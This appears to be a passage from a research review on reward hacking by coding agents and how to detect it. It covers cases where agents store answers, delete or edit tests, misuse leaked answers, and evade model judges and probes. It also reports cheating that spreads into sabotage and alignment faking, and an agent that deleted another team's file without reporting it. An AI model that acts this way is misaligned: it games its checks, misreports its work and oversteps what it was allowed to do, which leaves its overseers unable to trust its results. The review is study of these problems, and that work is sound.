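Held-out tests were much less useful in a study of programming-contest problems. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems, along with most of the tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit all of these files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

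Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, such as programs with stored answers, and three used shortcuts that happened to work on the visible tests. The other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. However, three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed all the held-out tests too.

The held-out tests added little because they came from the same pool as the visible ones. If a shortcut gives the wrong answer on 5% of the pool, it still passes ten held-out tests about 60% of the time. Splitting the pool differently would not expose a weakness that all its tests share.

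In the kernel study, by contrast, the private evaluation used the same code differently. KernelBench-Verified's hidden tests also changed the kind of input, so the negative numbers exposed the false ReLU kernel. However, the kernel study cannot show how many false gains its private evaluation missed, because it used that evaluation to define a false gain.

SpecBench applies the same idea to 30 larger programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features separately, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its features could not share information.

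Most failures were of this kind, but one agent replaced a C compiler with a 2,900-line table of stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search selected the table because selection used only the visible score.

A gap between visible and held-out scores can also arise without any attempt to exploit the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite from SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones, which the suite used to develop it had not tested for.

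When the agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. A visible test also no longer works as a held-out measure, so showing the agents more tests leaves less held-out evidence.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models exploited the public score more. The agents in that study built machine-learning systems in folders that also contained the answers used for the public score, while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent used those answers to raise its score.

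The results are compatible because the studies measured different failures. SpecBench's gap includes programs that a weak model could not build properly, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only misuse of the answers, which a capable agent may spot sooner. In a separate experiment, an explicit instruction not to exploit the score reduced the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. But instructions are not a dependable remedy, since they did not solve the timing problem in CUDA-L1 or stop agents from tailoring patches to the example script in GSO.

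### Reading the code, checking the files and planting exploits

Other detectors look for evidence of cheating rather than poor results on new tests. Each method can detect things that the others miss:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Wrong results or lost speed under new conditions | Faults that the new conditions do not trigger |
| Model judge | Stored answers or suspicious logic in the code | Subtle exploits, and faults it mistakes for poor engineering |
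| Checks on test files | Edited or deleted tests | Cheats inside the program itself |
| Planted exploits | Use of a known loophole | Any other exploit |

In EVILGENIE, the judges were best at detecting cheating. GPT-5 judged submissions by reading the problem and the final program. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known cheats. On the other nine, whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem, it wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two cheats. One of those nine problems had a test that expected a wrong answer. Because GPT-5 had not seen the tests, a program deliberately written to match that answer could look like an ordinary mistake.

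The evidence for this accuracy is thin. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cheats, and people mainly reviewed submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so any cheat that every method missed was probably not counted.

The check on test files raised six alarms, all for Gemini CLI. In five cases, the agent had deleted the files after its program passed. In the sixth, it had edited the test script, but the program it submitted was correct. The check detected the changes reliably, but none of them had caused a wrong program to be accepted.

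Judges did much worse on Deshpande and colleagues' collection of 517 coding session records. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, 249 of which contained no exploit, and three software engineers reviewed them. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. The comparison probably helped because the judge could measure suspicious sessions against ordinary ones. A judge could make similar comparisons within a GRPO group during training.

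The 63% is a macro F1 score, which combines missed exploits with false alarms and averages the results for honest and dishonest sessions, although the paper describes it as the share of exploits detected. On all 517 records, a judge that called every session honest would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits.

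These sessions were harder to judge than contest programs. They averaged 26 turns and were generated from a prompt for subtle exploits. Judges were fairly good at identifying tampering with tests but poor at recognising misuse of tools or leaked information. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the session had accepted the result. HackDetector's judge, by contrast, has an expert's patch for comparison.

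People and model judges can both be unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks and automatically records whether an agent uses them. Nobody has to interpret the code, but the measured rate of loophole use covers only the planted ones.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

An obvious next step is to lower the reward whenever a detector flags an answer. The detector then becomes part of the proxy, and training favours whatever it fails to notice. Suppose a model can solve a problem honestly in one attempt out of twenty, and any answer that appears correct earns 1. A judge catches 85% of one kind of cheat and 10% of another. The average rewards are:

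| Rule | Honest attempt | Cheat usually caught | Cheat usually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A caught cheat earns 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| A caught cheat earns −1 | 0.05 | −0.70 | 0.80 |

Giving caught cheats no reward is not enough here, because even the cheat that the judge usually catches earns three times as much reward on average as an honest attempt. A penalty removes that cheat's advantage but leaves the other cheat as the best choice. The judge's reported detection rate could then fall because the model has switched to cheats that the judge cannot detect. Measuring whether cheating has declined requires a check that is not used in the reward.

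Researchers tested such interventions on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They left a flaw in its training environment that let an answer interfere with the tests used to check it. Before training, the model exploited the flaw in about 0.09% of answers. After 200 GRPO updates, 79% of its answers on evaluation problems passed only because of the exploit.

A detector with perfect information nearly eliminated the problem, whether the researchers penalised the answers it flagged or excluded them from training. Penalties worked slightly better. With screening, the model kept trying to interfere with the tests even when its program was correct, because screening removed only the incorrect programs.

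The difference was greater with a language-model judge, which was only about 50% accurate during training. Penalties still prevented widespread cheating, but cheating was widespread by the end of two of the three runs with screening. Screening doesn't discourage the cheats that the judge catches, and those it misses still earn the full reward. With both methods, the model also learned less about solving the problems, because the judge often flagged honest answers.

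The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its answer. The probe was right only about 80% of the time, but penalties based on it kept cheating at zero. In runs that ended in widespread cheating, detectors had lost about 16 points of accuracy by the end. The model may have learned to evade them, though there were too few runs to establish this.

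### Effects beyond the original task

Learning to exploit a coding reward could also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those cheats were possible.

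The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding checks. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code used in safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

This experiment shows that exploitable rewards can have such effects, but not how often they do in normal training. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where the cheats worked. They also studied tests that a program could pass by cheating, and a model that learns to exploit timing noise may not change in the same way.

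The wider misbehaviour decreased when the researchers prevented the cheating, used more varied safety training, or told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the behaviour no longer spread to other areas, probably because the model was no longer learning to do something it treated as forbidden.

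Inoculation prompting worked less well in the experiments with Qwen 3 4B, where researchers used it to prevent the cheating itself. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with a lot. The two sets of results do not conflict, because the Qwen experiments did not measure whether misbehaviour spread to other tasks.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open study at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report some spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour. Other experiments with open models have produced reward hacking without severe misbehaviour elsewhere. Earlier safety training may have prevented the spread, or the models' training data may have included enough about coding agents that cheat on tests for the models to learn cheating as a narrow habit.

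A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A model can also learn the wrong lesson without producing any wrong answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* says a model can exploit such patterns in its environment even when the reward is well designed.

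Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI want to measure how far a model acts for the sake of reward. They train contrasting beliefs into it and compare the resulting behaviour. In an invented example, one copy of a coding model believes that graders check memory use and another believes that they do not. If only the first copy avoids wasting memory, the model's memory use depends on what it expects to be graded. Ordinary tests could not show this if both copies produced correct, fast programs.

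Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

The effect carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If an optimisation system puts earlier candidates into the prompt for the next attempt, removing a false gain from the results is therefore not enough if later agents can still read it.

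### Rates in current models

The safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines results from the tracker's page with three that InternetUA reports for Claude and Grok and one for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
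|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide range shows that capable agents do not have to cheat often. However, the scenarios are ordinary agent tasks, not code optimisation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. A model that avoids this behaviour may still write a kernel whose speedup disappears in a full training run.
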